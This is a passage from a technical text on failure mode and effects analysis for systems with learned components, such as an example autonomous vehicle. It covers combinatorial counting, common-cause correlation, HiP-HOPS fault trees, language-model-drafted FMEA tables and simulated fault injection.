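A team can use the probability of multiple failures to decide how many simultaneous failures to analyse. Twenty units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of working and failed units, but only 211 of these have two failures or fewer. If each unit fails independently with a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of three or more failing together is about one in 900,000.

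Analysts can also rank combinations without removing any. Xiao and colleagues (2011) merge several failure modes into one entry and multiply its risk priority number by a weight for how important the causes are to the system. This can help a team choose what to read first, but someone still has to score just as many entries. The result is also still a product of ordinal scores, so Wheeler's objection applies.

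### Analysing small groups first

Clark (2013), in *Failure Mode Modular De-Composition*, reduces the work by analysing components in groups. An engineer groups a few components that work together, finds out how the group as a whole can fail, and then treats it as a single component with those failure modes. The engineer then combines these new components into larger groups in the same way, up to the whole system.

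Clark measures the work by counting the checks needed to compare every failure mode with every other component. A system of 81 components with three failure modes each needs 81 × 3 × 80 = 19,440 checks. Grouping the components in threes, then grouping those groups in threes until one remains, gives 27 + 9 + 3 + 1 = 40 groups. Each group needs 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 checks, so the total falls to 720. This assumes that each group also has only three failure modes, however many its members have between them.

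The formula gives 9 × (N − 1) checks for N components in this arrangement, so the number of checks grows linearly, not logarithmically as Clark describes it. This is still much better than checking every component against every other, where doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the work.

The number of checks depends heavily on the choice of groups. For an oscillator circuit, the full comparison needed 468 checks. The first groups that Clark identified reduced this only to 328, because one large group remained at the top level. Smaller groups on more levels reduced it to 37.

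The same arrangement reduces the number of pairs even more than the number of single failures. The 81 components form 29,160 pairs of failure modes from different components. Each group of three forms 27, so the 40 groups form only 1,080. Two failures in distant parts of the system are still analyzed together at a higher level, as failures of the groups that contain them. Clark also uses the count to check that an analysis is complete. A temperature sensor circuit with three resistors, each of which can fail open or shorted, has six possible single failures and 12 possible pairs, so an engineer who lists fewer than 18 cases has missed at least one.

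The reduction is smaller for the example vehicle. Suppose the two detectors and the tracker form one group, the motion predictor, planner and brake controller form another, and each group as a whole has five failure modes. There are 75 pairs within each group and 25 pairs of group-level failure modes, for a total of 175 instead of 375.

Grouping loses detail. At the top level, "pedestrian missing from the list" might mean that the pedestrian was missed in one image or for a whole second, and the planner may react differently to the two. Grouping may also hide connections between components. Clark's example is the small capacitors that steady the power supply to logic chips. If one shorts, it can bring down the supply to every other chip, including chips in other groups. Clark suggests letting such a component belong to several groups.

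In the vehicle, the brake controller affects the camera by making the nose dip, although the two are in different groups. A processor that runs both the camera detector and the motion predictor would be even closer to the capacitor example, because an overload could delay both. The team can find such connections by including physical effects and shared hardware in the interface matrix and filling it in before choosing the groups.

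### Covering every pair of conditions in a few runs

Software testers face the same growth when a program has many settings. They often use a covering array, a list of tests in which every pair of values from different settings appears at least once. Each test covers many pairs, so the list can be short. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (Sanchez, 2016) reports a comparison of 11 tools in which 10 to 16 tests were enough for 100 settings with two values each. Those settings have about 10³⁰ possible combinations.

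Four tests cover all pairs of the three conditions that affect the camera detector.

| Test | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | Fully visible |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Half hidden |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Half hidden |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Fully visible |

Complete testing would need eight tests. The array covers each pair of night, rain and a half-hidden pedestrian, but the four tests it omits include the one that combines all three, which is probably the hardest case.

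Whether this matters depends on how many conditions a failure needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this for ordinary software between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, and most involve one or two. The best-known figures come from a NASA database application, although Sanchez presents them as an average over several programs. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give lower figures for a web server.

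| Conditions needed to trigger the failure | NASA database, share of failures | Web server, share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| One | 67% | About 40% |
| Two or fewer | 93% | About 70% |
| Three or fewer | 98% | Almost 90% |

Testing all pairs would therefore have caught 93% of the failures in one program and about 70% in the other. Kuhn and colleagues themselves call the results "not conclusive". Sanchez warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more, and that it fails if testers choose the wrong values for each setting.

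Pairwise testing can still save much work. In one case study that Sanchez describes, a program had about 112 million possible input combinations. Nineteen pairwise tests found the same ten defects as 1,090 tests that relied on a specialist's intuition.

There are good reasons to doubt that the percentages apply to learned components. A program's behaviour often changes at explicit conditions in its code. NIST's example is a fault that appears only when the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2. A neural network has no such conditions and combines thousands of pixel values at once. "Night" and "rain" are the analyst's labels for groups of images, and whether the network misses a person may also depend on the person's posture, the colour of their coat and the angle of a street lamp.

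A single test also reveals less about a network than about a conventional program. If a program fails whenever two conditions coincide, one test of that pair will normally expose the bug. The camera detector in the functional table misses one half-hidden pedestrian in 50, so a team needs about 150 encounters for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. The four-row array would need about 600 encounters, 150 for each row.

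Covering arrays are less suitable for the failures themselves. A team could treat each of the six components as a setting with six values, "working" and the five failure modes. Any two components have 36 pairs of values, so the array needs at least 36 runs, far fewer than 46,656. But most of the values are failures, so about five of the six components would fail at once in a typical run. If the vehicle stopped because its brakes were stuck on, the team would learn nothing about the two detectors from that run. It is better to test each pair of failures separately and use a covering array to choose the operating conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six tests can cover every pair of their values.

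### Failures that share a cause

AutoSteve and the formula for identical units both multiply probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent. AutoSteve handles dependence well when one failure causes another. If a short circuit blows a fuse, the simulation treats the blown fuse as an effect of the short circuit, so the two count as one failure. But it cannot represent an outside condition that makes two separate components fail together.

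The effect of such a condition follows from the definition of correlation. Let p and q be the probabilities of failures A and B. Their correlation r is the amount by which the chance of both exceeds pq, divided by √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Rearranged, this gives

P(A and B) = pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

If p and q are both 0.001 and r is 0.1, the first term is 0.000001 and the second is about 0.0001. A joint failure is therefore about 100 times more likely than it would be if the failures were independent. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, when one detector fails, the other also fails about one time in ten.

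The multiplier is roughly r/p when the two probabilities are equal, so it grows as components become more reliable. Errors from applying AutoSteve's default threshold are therefore worst among the failures that look rarest. If each failure has a chance of one in 100,000, assuming independence puts the chance of both at one in ten billion, and the threshold removes the pair. With r = 0.1, the chance of both is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the threshold.

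Two components' failures can be correlated even if neither component influences the other. Suppose a parked van hides most of the pedestrian in 1% of encounters. In those encounters, each detector misses her 10% of the time, independently of the other. In all other encounters, neither detector misses her. Each detector then has an overall miss rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Both miss her in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of encounters, so the correlation between their misses is about 0.1.

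Triples are affected even more. If the motion predictor also fails in 10% of the encounters with a van, and never otherwise, all three fail in one encounter in 100,000. If the failures were independent, the rate would be one in a billion. A team that assumed independence and stopped at pairs because triples seemed too unlikely would underestimate the rate of triple failures by a factor of 10,000.

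In the same example, the failures are independent within the encounters with a van, so a team that analyses this condition separately can multiply their probabilities to get the correct joint probability. Splitting the table by operating condition adds cases but makes the likelihood cut more reliable, though only for conditions that the team has identified.

Learned components have several common causes that pumps and valves do not.

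| Common cause | Example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training data | Both detectors learned from the same daytime drives, so both miss people at night | Separate recordings for each detector |
| Shared surroundings | A parked van hides a pedestrian from the camera and the radar | A sensor in a different position |
| Shared base model | The travel agent's planning and booking models both read 05/04 as 4 May | A check in ordinary code against the request |
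| Shared labelling rules | The training and test images both leave people on mobility scooters unlabelled | A test set that another team labels |

The case in the last row is the hardest to detect because the test set contains the same error as the training set. The detector misses a person on a scooter, but the test set has no label for her, so the test counts the result as correct.

Language models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one set of benchmark questions, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different companies. The 60% figure measures how often two models' answers match once both are wrong, so it can't replace r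 in the formula. But if a control uses one model to check another's answer, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the answer is correct than it appears.

Measuring the correlation between two particular components takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that two detectors miss the same pedestrian in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, a team needs about 30,000 independent encounters with no joint miss. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the rate expected if the detectors fail independently, the team needs about three million such encounters.

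Giving each known common cause its own row and tracing all its effects together takes less work. The row "van hides the pedestrian" would include both detectors and the motion predictor. Ten such causes add ten rows, however many components each one affects. These rows also keep the most dangerous pairs and triples of failures in the analysis when a likelihood threshold would have removed them. Finding the causes still depends on the team's knowledge of the data, the road and the models.

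### Planner failures after a late detection

A failure in one component can also make the next component more likely to fail. If the detectors find a pedestrian late, the planner has less time and may choose badly even though the object list is now correct. An analyst then needs the planner's failure rate after a late detection as well as its ordinary rate.

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, built a model with separate values for the two. Their simulated car moves at random between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether a hazard requires it to brake. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. When a hazard appears, perception either detects it at once or misses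 it for an average of 0.8 to 2.9 seconds, depending on the state.

No suitable data existed for the failure rates of the planner, which here includes any safety monitor that checks its decisions. Popov and colleagues therefore assumed a range of values to see how much each rate mattered. In different experiments, they set the planner's failure rate after a late detection at 2, 100 or 1,000 times its ordinary rate.

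The higher rate made almost no difference. In ten experiments that varied several values at once, the accident probabilities fell into two groups, depending on how often the planner failed after a timely detection. Popov and colleagues explain that an accident by the other route is rare because it requires perception and the planner to fail on the same hazard.

But this result depends on the assumption that perception overlooks at most one hazard in 10,000, a rate they describe as quite small given the measured reliability of real systems. A rough calculation instead uses the camera detector's miss rates from the functional table, assuming the radar doesn't help, and keeps their rates of 0.00001 after a timely detection and 0.001 after a late one.

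| Share of hazards overlooked | Planner's average failure rate | Compared with perfect perception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000, as in the model | 0.0000101 | 1% higher |
| 1 in 1,000, the detector's overall rate | 0.000011 | 10% higher |
| 1 in 50, for half-hidden pedestrians | 0.00003 | About three times as high |

The dependence between perception and planning is negligible in the first row but dominant in the last. A team that used only the overall miss rate would probably drop the pair, even though it accounts for about two-thirds of the planner's failures with half-hidden pedestrians.

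Varying the assumptions in this way can still save work. If the accident probability hardly changes across a value's plausible range, a rough estimate of that value is enough, and the team can focus on measuring the others. The range has to include the worst operating conditions as well as the average.

Popov and colleagues see no conceptual difficulty in collecting the missing data, since a company would only have to record how many hazards led to accidents and how many did not. They add that estimates based on rare events have wide margins of error. If the perception system misses one hazard in 1,000 and the planner then fails in one of every 1,000 of those cases, a fleet will encounter about a million hazards for each joint failure it records.

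## Generating FMEA tables from architecture models

An FMEA table that covers operating conditions and pairs of failures quickly becomes too long to write by hand, and a design change can make many of its rows wrong. Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) note in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* that engineers mostly write FMEA documents in ordinary prose, with inconsistent terms and weak links to system models. This makes the documents hard to maintain and reuse. A model-based FMEA is easier to keep up to date because a program can regenerate the table whenever the design changes.

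Some programs use fault simulation, which means they insert a fault into a model of how the system behaves, run the model and record what changed. Others use failure logic. For each component, engineers state the bad outputs that each internal fault or bad input causes, and the program joins these statements along the connections between components. Fault simulation suits electrical circuits because engineers know the physics. Failure logic doesn't require a model of the physics, but its results can only be as good as the engineers' statements.

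### Simulating faults in a car's wiring

*Combining functional and structural reasoning for safety analysis of electrical designs* (Price, Snooke and colleagues, 1997) describes FLAME, a program that produces an FMEA for a car's electrical systems. The engineer imports the circuit diagram and lists the circuit's functions, such as "dipped beam" and "main beam". Each function is linked to the state of a component, so "main beam" occurs when current flows through the main lamps. The engineer also lists a few events, such as switching the dipped beam on and off, then the main beam.

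FLAME first runs these events on a working circuit to find out which functions to expect. It then inserts one fault, repeats the events and records the differences. If the output wire from the dipped-beam switch breaks, closing the switch gives "no lights" instead of "dipped beam", and this difference becomes the effect in the table. The severity and detection scores come from a database with separate values for a function that is absent when expected and one that is present when not expected.

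The simulation doesn't need wire lengths or fuse ratings, so engineers can run it early in the design. Every part of the circuit has a resistance of zero, "load" or infinity, and a broken wire has infinite resistance. The program finds the paths that carry current. If one of them passes through the coil of a relay, the program closes the relay's switch and analyses the circuit again, repeating this until nothing changes.

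Price and colleagues estimate that an engineer would need at least a week to write the FMEA for a simple headlight circuit with 92 failure modes. The FLAME program took about ten minutes, and the engineer then needed a couple of hours to check the results. When the engineer gave the main and dipped beams separate fuses, only eight entries changed, and FLAME could show just those. FLAME analysed single failures, while AutoSteve, which reduced the possible failures of a car's exterior lights to 342 cases, applied the same kind of comparison between expected and actual functions to combinations of failures.

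FLAME could simulate about 85% of the circuitry in a car of the time. It had more trouble with partial faults. For example, a corroded switch contact lets less current through and dims the lamp, but FLAME reported that the function occurred because some current still flowed.

Snooke and Lee (2014), in *Qualitative Order of Magnitude Energy-Flow-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, reduce this problem by giving resistances several levels, each far larger than the one below. The largest resistance determines the total for components in series, and the smallest determines it for components in parallel. If an analyst exaggerates the corrosion by placing the contact's resistance one level above the lamp's, the program predicts a current one level too low. The method also covers fluids, with pressure in place of voltage, and Snooke and Lee apply it to an aircraft fuel system and a domestic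 heating system.

Some results are ambiguous because the model leaves out exact numbers. If two influences of the same level act in opposite directions, the program can't determine which is stronger and returns a question mark. A similar model of the example vehicle's tracker would return one if the camera placed a pedestrian too far left and the radar placed her too far right. Snooke and Lee consider such results useful when they reflect real possibilities, because they show where the exact design values matter.

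A fixed list of events can also miss an effect that depends on timing. A model checker avoids this, and the BMW team used one to find that two driving modes could be active at once.

### Tracing a failure back with HiP-HOPS

*Semi-Automatic FMEA supporting complex systems with combinations and sequences of failures* (Walker, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2009) builds FMEA tables from failure logic using the tool HiP-HOPS (Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies). Engineers annotate each component with its output deviations, the ways its output can be wrong. These can be errors of provision (missing or unwanted output), timing (early or late) or value (too high or too low).

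Their example is a pump:

| Output deviation | Causes |
|---|---|
| No outflow | No power OR mechanical failure OR blockage OR no inflow |
| Unwanted outflow | Unwanted power |
| Low outflow | Partial blockage OR low power |
| High outflow | High power |

Some causes are faults inside the pump, and others are deviations in what it receives. A company can keep the annotation in a library and reuse it for every pump of that type. But the example omits low inflow as a cause of low outflow. In a real analysis, this omission would hide every upstream failure that reduces the flow without stopping it.

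The program starts from a failure of the whole system, such as "the motor gets no fuel". It looks up the causes of that failure, follows each bad input to the component that sent it, and repeats the lookup there until only internal faults remain. The result is a fault tree, a diagram in which AND and OR gates connect the system failure to its causes.

The program then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together cause the system failure and would not do so if any one were removed. If failure A alone causes the system failure, the program drops the set {A, B}.

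Walker and colleagues give an example with four component failures, A to D, and two system failures:

- System failure 1 has the minimal cut sets {A} and {B, C}.
- System failure 2 has the minimal cut sets {A}, {B} and {C, D}.

To turn these into an FMEA, the program takes each component failure in turn and looks for every set that contains it.

| Failure | Together with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing else | System failures 1 and 2 |
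| B | Nothing else | System failure 2 |
| B | C | System failure 1 |
| C | B | System failure 1 |
| C | D | System failure 2 |
| D | C | System failure 2 |

A single-failure table would list no system effect for C or D, since neither causes a system failure alone. This table shows that each does so in combination with one other failure. The rows have to be read together, however, because the row for B with C lists only system failure 1, but system failure 2 also occurs because B alone causes it.

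Working backwards saves effort because the program never examines a combination that leads nowhere. In the handbook's fuel system with four valves, an analyst who works forwards has to judge 24 pairs of failures. Working backwards, the fuel stops if

(BVA closed OR CVA closed) AND (BVB closed OR CVB closed).

Multiplying this out gives the four catastrophic pairs. The tree for "nobody can shut off the flow" gives the two critical ones, and the other 18 pairs never come up. Walker and colleagues report that the whole process typically takes seconds for systems with hundreds of components.

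The number of minimal cut sets can still grow exponentially. If a system fails only when n redundant lines have all failed, and each line can fail in m ways, the tree has mⁿ minimal cut sets. Two lines with two ways each give the four pairs above. Ten lines with five ways each give 9,765,625 sets of ten failures, each of which causes the system failure. A program can discard sets with more than a chosen number of failures as it runs, which is reasonable if the failures are independent.

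The reduction also exposes false redundancy. In Walker and colleagues' simplified electronic braking system, a comparator passes on a brake command only if two control units agree, but for each wheel both units read the same rotation sensor. If that sensor reads too high, both units give the same wrong command and the wheel locks. In the fault tree, "sensor high AND sensor high" reduces to "sensor high", so that sensor fault is a minimal cut set on its own.

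### Failures whose order matters

Logical AND doesn't distinguish between orders of events. For example, a system may have a primary unit, a standby unit and a switch that activates the standby when the primary fails. If the switch fails before the primary, the output is lost. If the primary fails first, the switch has already activated the standby, so a later switch failure does no harm.

Pandora, an extension of the logic in HiP-HOPS, adds three operators for such cases.

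| Operator | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Priority-AND | X < Y | X and Y both occur, X first |
| Simultaneous-AND | X & Y | X and Y occur at the same time |
| Priority-OR | X \| Y | X occurs, and Y has not occurred by then |

Let P, S and W stand for faults in the primary, the standby and the switch. Writing AND as a dot and OR as a plus sign, the system loses its output if

P · (S + (W < P) + (W & P)).

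"W before P" already implies that P occurs, and so does "W at the same time as P", so the expression reduces to

P · S + (W < P) + (W & P).

These are the minimal cut sequences, which are minimal cut sets with any necessary order included. The table built from them has an extra column for the sequence. It has no row for a switch that fails after the primary, because that sequence causes no loss of output.

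Pandora's rules also remove impossible sequences, including those where the contradiction is only implied. In "X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X", for example, the first two parts imply that X comes before Z, which contradicts the third.

Walker and colleagues use the braking system to show that order can also change the severity. They consider the two left wheels of a car that drives on the right.

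| What locks | Effect |
|---|---|
| Front wheel only | Not critical, since the other three wheels still work |
| Front wheel, then rear wheel | The car may veer into oncoming traffic |
| Both at once | Very critical, because the driver is surprised by sudden braking and turning |
| Rear wheel, then front wheel | Limited |

A fault on the data bus locks both wheels at once. If the front brake has already locked, the same fault locks the rear one, completing the dangerous front-then-rear sequence. The program finds these sequences, but engineers supply the effects in the table, using their judgement of how a car handles.

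The operators record only the order of events. Engineers still need a model with a clock to represent how much time passed between two failures, which mattered in the BMW system.

### AADL, AltaRica and SysML

Engineers can attach failure logic to models in several languages. HiP-HOPS works with EAST-ADL, a language for car electronics, and can combine functions, hardware and software in one analysis.

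| Language | What engineers write about failures | How a tool finds the effects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AADL with its error annex | The error types that each component sends, receives or stops, with error states if needed | It follows the errors along the connections or builds fault trees | Every component needs an annotation in addition to its design model |
| AltaRica | The states of each component, the events that change them and the resulting outputs | It simulates sequences of events or compiles the model into fault trees | Engineers usually build a separate model for safety, which has to match the design |
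| SysML | Nothing by default; add-ons supply failure modes and causes | It depends on the add-on, and many tools export the model to a separate analysis program | Two teams may attach different meanings to the same diagram |

AADL is closest to HiP-HOPS. Its error types resemble the output deviations, and they can propagate between software and the processor that runs it. This would show that an overloaded processor delays both the camera detector and the motion predictor. AltaRica is useful when a component's response depends on earlier events, as with the standby unit. A company that already has SysML diagrams may prefer to extend them, but a diagram of normal data flow doesn't show what a component does with bad data.

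### Failure logic for the tracker

The example vehicle's tracker is rule-based, so an engineer can derive its failure logic from the rules. As before, it lists any object that either detector reports and averages two positions if they are less than three metres apart. Suppose it also waits for both detectors before sending a list.

| Output deviation | Causes |
|---|---|
| Missing pedestrian | (Camera misses her AND radar misses her) OR tracker crashes |
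| Ghost object | Camera adds a ghost OR radar adds a ghost OR the two positions are more than three metres apart |
| Shifted position | Camera misplaces her OR radar misplaces her OR one sensor is out of alignment |
| Late list | Camera is late OR radar is late OR the processor is overloaded |

The ghost row shows that a failure can change type as it passes through a component. If the camera places the pedestrian four metres from where the radar does, the tracker lists two people, so a wrong value at the input becomes an unwanted object at the output.

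The position row leaves out masking, in which a second failure cancels or hides the first. Logic built only from AND and OR can't represent masking, because in such logic an additional failure never makes things better. The program would list the camera's position error as a sufficient cause of a collision and omit its combination with a radar ghost. This errs on the side of caution, but the engineers wouldn't learn about the masking.

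Tracing the missing pedestrian further back gives a more useful result. Suppose the camera detector misses her if its lens is blocked, if the network fails on her dark coat, or if a parked van hides her. The radar detector misses her if its hardware fails or if the van hides her. The tracker's list then leaves her out if

(lens + coat + van) · (radar fault + van) + tracker crash.

The minimal cut sets are {van}, {tracker crash}, {lens, radar fault} and {coat, radar fault}. The van appears alone because it is on both sides of the AND, like the rotation sensor in the braking system. The program finds this common cause without anyone comparing pairs, but only if someone has entered it under both detectors with the same name. If one supplier writes "van" and the other writes "occlusion", the program treats them as separate failures.

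### Failure logic for a learned component

The entry "van hides her" implies that each detector always misses a pedestrian behind a van, but in the earlier example each missed her in only 10% of such encounters. An analyst can represent the 10% chance by adding two events, "camera misses her behind a van" and "radar misses her behind a van". The minimal cut set then contains three events, and its probability is one in 10,000, as in the earlier calculation.

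The order of a cut set is a poor guide to its importance when some of its members are uncertain responses rather than faults. If a blocked lens and a radar fault each have a probability of one in 1,000, the pair is 100 times less likely than the van case. Yet a program set to discard cut sets above order two would keep the pair and drop the van case.

The motion predictor is harder to analyse because nobody wrote its rules. If the tracker places a pedestrian one metre too far to the side, the predictor may or may not still forecast that she will cross the road, depending on her posture, her speed and whatever else the network has learned to use. An engineer could write "shifted position causes wrong forecast" as a worst case. But if every learned component has entries like this, almost any bad input leads to a system failure, and the table no longer helps anyone set priorities.

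A team can measure the response by testing the component alone. Suppose it takes 1,000 recordings of people stepping into the road, all of which the predictor forecast correctly, and moves each person one metre towards the pavement in the object list. If the predictor now forecasts no crossing in 300 of them, the team can enter a probability of 0.3 instead of treating the effect as certain. The number holds only for that size of error and that mix of recordings, so the team would need separate numbers for other conditions, as it does for the occurrence score.

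Combinations of bad inputs cause more work. With four kinds of input error, there are 15 combinations of one or more. A common shortcut assumes that each error acts independently. If a shifted position causes a wrong forecast in 30% of cases and a late list does so in 10%, the two together would do so in

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) = 37%

of cases. Nothing in a neural network guarantees this, and the true figure could be far higher if the forecast relies on position when speed is out of date and the reverse. The team should at least measure the pairs that share a cause.

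Earlier work covers parts of the problem. EMPERROR models errors that start inside a detector but not the detector's response to a damaged image, and Popov and colleagues had to assume the planner's failure rate after a late detection. Walker and colleagues calculate probabilities in HiP-HOPS only for hardware. That restriction makes sense for ordinary software, whose faults have no natural failure rate. For a learned component, a rate measured under stated conditions is better than an empty cell, and a team can repeat the measurement after each retraining without changing how the components connect.

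Measurement can only cover input errors that someone has listed. It also tests the component in isolation, whereas in a moving vehicle one forecast changes what the cameras record next. Injecting errors into a full driving simulation accounts for this feedback.

### Language models that draft FMEA tables

Language models can write plausible FMEA rows in seconds. Several recent studies have compared the results with experts' work, but they mostly test whether models can list components, failure modes and scores, which is a different task from deriving how a failure affects a particular system.

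In *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment*, Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues (2025) had models list the parts of a machine that can fail, then compared the lists with FMEAs that experts had written for industrial equipment. Entries counted as matching if their meanings were close enough. The models had access to similar examples from a collection of several hundred expert FMEAs.

| Method | Share of the experts' components found | Share of suggested components that matched |
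|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no examples | 17.6% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3, 15 examples | 60.5% | 56.9% |
| Five outputs combined, keeping everything | 66.9% | 45.7% |
| Five outputs combined, keeping only what all five contained | 30.9% | 91.0% |

The paper's summary gives a recall of 0.669 and a precision of 0.91, but these come from different settings. At 91% precision, the list omits more than two-thirds of the experts' components. For an FMEA, the setting that keeps everything is usually better, because an engineer can quickly delete an irrelevant component but may never notice a missing one. Leaving out a component also leaves out all of its failure modes. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. The large gain from examples suggests that results will be poor for new kinds of system, such as language-model agents, for which few companies have expert FMEAs to show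 the model.

The tool still saved time. An experienced reliability engineer used it to create 100 FMEAs and needed about four hours for each, including corrections, whereas an FMEA traditionally takes several person-days.

In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) looked for failure modes that experts had missed in the Radiation Planning Assistant, software that outlines organs and plans radiotherapy. Two earlier expert studies had found 68 failure modes in one type of plan and 290 in the wider workflow. Team members questioned four language models however they liked and collected 190 candidates. They rejected 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 new failure modes.

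Only three of the 79 failure modes scored above the team's threshold for high risk, and all three concerned unclear responsibility. In the worst, staff assume that the software or a colleague has already checked the plan, so nobody checks it. A team of engineers can easily overlook use errors like these, and two groups of users in South Africa found them plausible. But the study had no comparison group, and the same people might have found new failure modes in another meeting without language models. The study also didn't measure how many of the experts' 290 failure modes the models would have found.

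The models' scores were much less useful than their suggestions. Their average risk priority number was 110, compared with 36 for the experts, who scored the failures without consulting the models' figures. Part of the gap arose because the team kept the higher score whenever duplicates disagreed, but that can't explain the poor agreement on ranking. The agreement index was 0.53, which means that for two failure modes with different scores, the models and the experts agreed on the riskier one about 53% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so there was almost no agreement, although Nair and colleagues call it modest.

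*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) reports better scores for car systems. The tool it describes reads a system diagram. It extracted signals and classified components with 92% accuracy against expert-validated answers, and its accuracy for severity, occurrence and detection scores was 70% to 90%. The results depended heavily on the quality of the diagram, and the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect a failure. The two studies used different measures, so the difference in scoring doesn't show that cars are easier to analyse than radiotherapy.

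Language models do best when the answer is already written down. *A Retrieval Augmented Generation System for Automated Functional Safety Analysis* describes a system that searches the documentation of AUTOSAR, a standard software architecture for cars, before the language model writes its analysis. On 15 safety-critical modules, the system found all 95 documented dependencies and invented none. Three safety engineers judged its analyses useful as first drafts. This test would not cover undocumented dependencies, such as the one between the brakes and the camera when braking makes the car's nose dip.

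High accuracy per entry can also hide a serious error. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025), which uses language models to build diagnostic models of a system, warns that one missing element can break the logic even if nearly all the others are right. In the tracker example, the failure logic for the missing pedestrian has six entries: three causes for the camera, two for the radar, and the tracker crash. If a language model drafting these entries omits only the van from the radar's causes, five of the six (83%) are still correct, but the program reports that the van is dangerous only together with a radar fault, so the most important common cause is missing from the list of single failures.

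Well-written text makes such an omission harder to notice. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by language models with ones written by experts. The texts scored as very similar on an automatic measure, but manual comparison found that the models fixed requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much. An FMEA contains many estimates, and an occurrence score of 4 looks the same whether or not it is based on test data.

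*Facilitating Fault Tree Analysis with Generative AI* (2026) therefore proposes that the analyst build the fault tree and the model only suggest further causes. Researchers at the University of York instead had a language model analyse failure logic and draw the resulting tree. Their instructions explicitly covered redundancy and common causes, according to *Part one*, the university's blog post about the tool.

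For the example vehicle, a language model could suggest causes for each deviation in the tracker's table, and an engineer could check them against the tracker's rules. A program such as HiP-HOPS would then derive the combinations, so the language model would not have to trace every path through the system. The language model's mistakes would be in short statements about one component, where an engineer is most likely to find them. The motion predictor has no such rules, so a suggested cause is only a hypothesis until someone tests the network with that input.

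A better accuracy test would compare minimal cut sets instead of table entries. Researchers could remove one known cause from a finished expert analysis, ask the model to complete it, and add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that are still missing. With the figures used for the tracker, leaving out the van would count 100 times as much as leaving out the blocked lens.

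## Dynamic FMEA by simulation and fault injection

Engineers use the term "dynamic FMEA" to mean either continually updating the FMEA table with data from operation or making the system fail, usually in a simulator, and recording the effects.

*SQUADfps* (2021) describes how to update an FMEA in factories that often rearrange their machines. Software recalculates the FMEA for each product and set of machines, multiplying the severity of a failure in that product by the machine's occurrence score. If a camera supervises a robot arm that places parts, the occurrence score for misplaced parts falls. Engineers also add failures they have seen in production that were missing from the model.

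A vehicle maker could do the same for the camera detector by replacing the guessed occurrence rank of 5 with a miss rate from its fleet. Younus and colleagues note that even tools that draw on field data are still limited because FMEA records are static. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes software that imports measurements from simulations and sensors and revises the estimated risks between missions, for example after an aircraft has taxied several times.

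But a team can only update the table with failures that have already happened. To learn the effects of missing a pedestrian before it happens on the road, the team has to cause the failure deliberately.

### From a row to a simulated run

Shchurov and Mařík define fault injection as deliberately inserting faults into a system to see how it responds. A failure mode in the plain FMEA table, such as "missing output", is too vague to inject because it doesn't specify when the output disappears or for how long, so the team adds four details to each failure mode.

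| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | The object list that the tracker sends to the planner |
| Start time | When the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead |
| Duration | One, two or three seconds |
| Size | One object removed from the list |

The team then runs the same scenario with and without the fault, keeping the weather, traffic and random seed fixed. Suppose the vehicle travels at 50 km/h, brakes at 6 m/s² as soon as the list includes the pedestrian, and needs 16 metres to stop.

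| Fault lasts | Distance left when braking starts | Result | Effect class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 40 metres | Stops 24 metres short of her | None |
| 1 second | 26 metres | Stops 10 metres short | Smaller margin |
| 2 seconds | 12 metres | Hits her at 24 km/h | Collision |
| 3 seconds | Never brakes | Hits her at 50 km/h | Collision at full speed |

One failure mode has three different effects here, but the plain table has room for only one. The team could instead record that an omission of less than about 1.7 seconds does not cause a collision in this scenario. The entry also has to state the scenario, because this threshold drops to 0.3 seconds if the pedestrian steps out only 20 metres ahead.

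Most teams record the time to collision as well as collisions, because counting only collisions would make the one-second fault look harmless. The time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the vehicle approaches it. At 40 metres and 50 km/h, it is 2.9 seconds. For steering faults, teams record whether the vehicle left its lane.

The team also has to check that the simulator produced the fault the team requested. *Alpha* (Joy, 2026) injected faults into a simulated robot arm that moves blocks, including requested sensor delays of about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds. The robot made its plan after 0.5 seconds of simulated time, when no older observation existed, so all three delays were actually 0.5 seconds. The block's recorded position was off by 2.5 centimetres, which the gripper could tolerate. Without the check, an FMEA would have listed a 1.5-second delay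 as harmless. The probability of a fault can also differ from the one set. Joy randomly decides whether the grip slips once per lift, because doing so at each of the simulator's 240 steps per second would make a slip practically certain at any setting.

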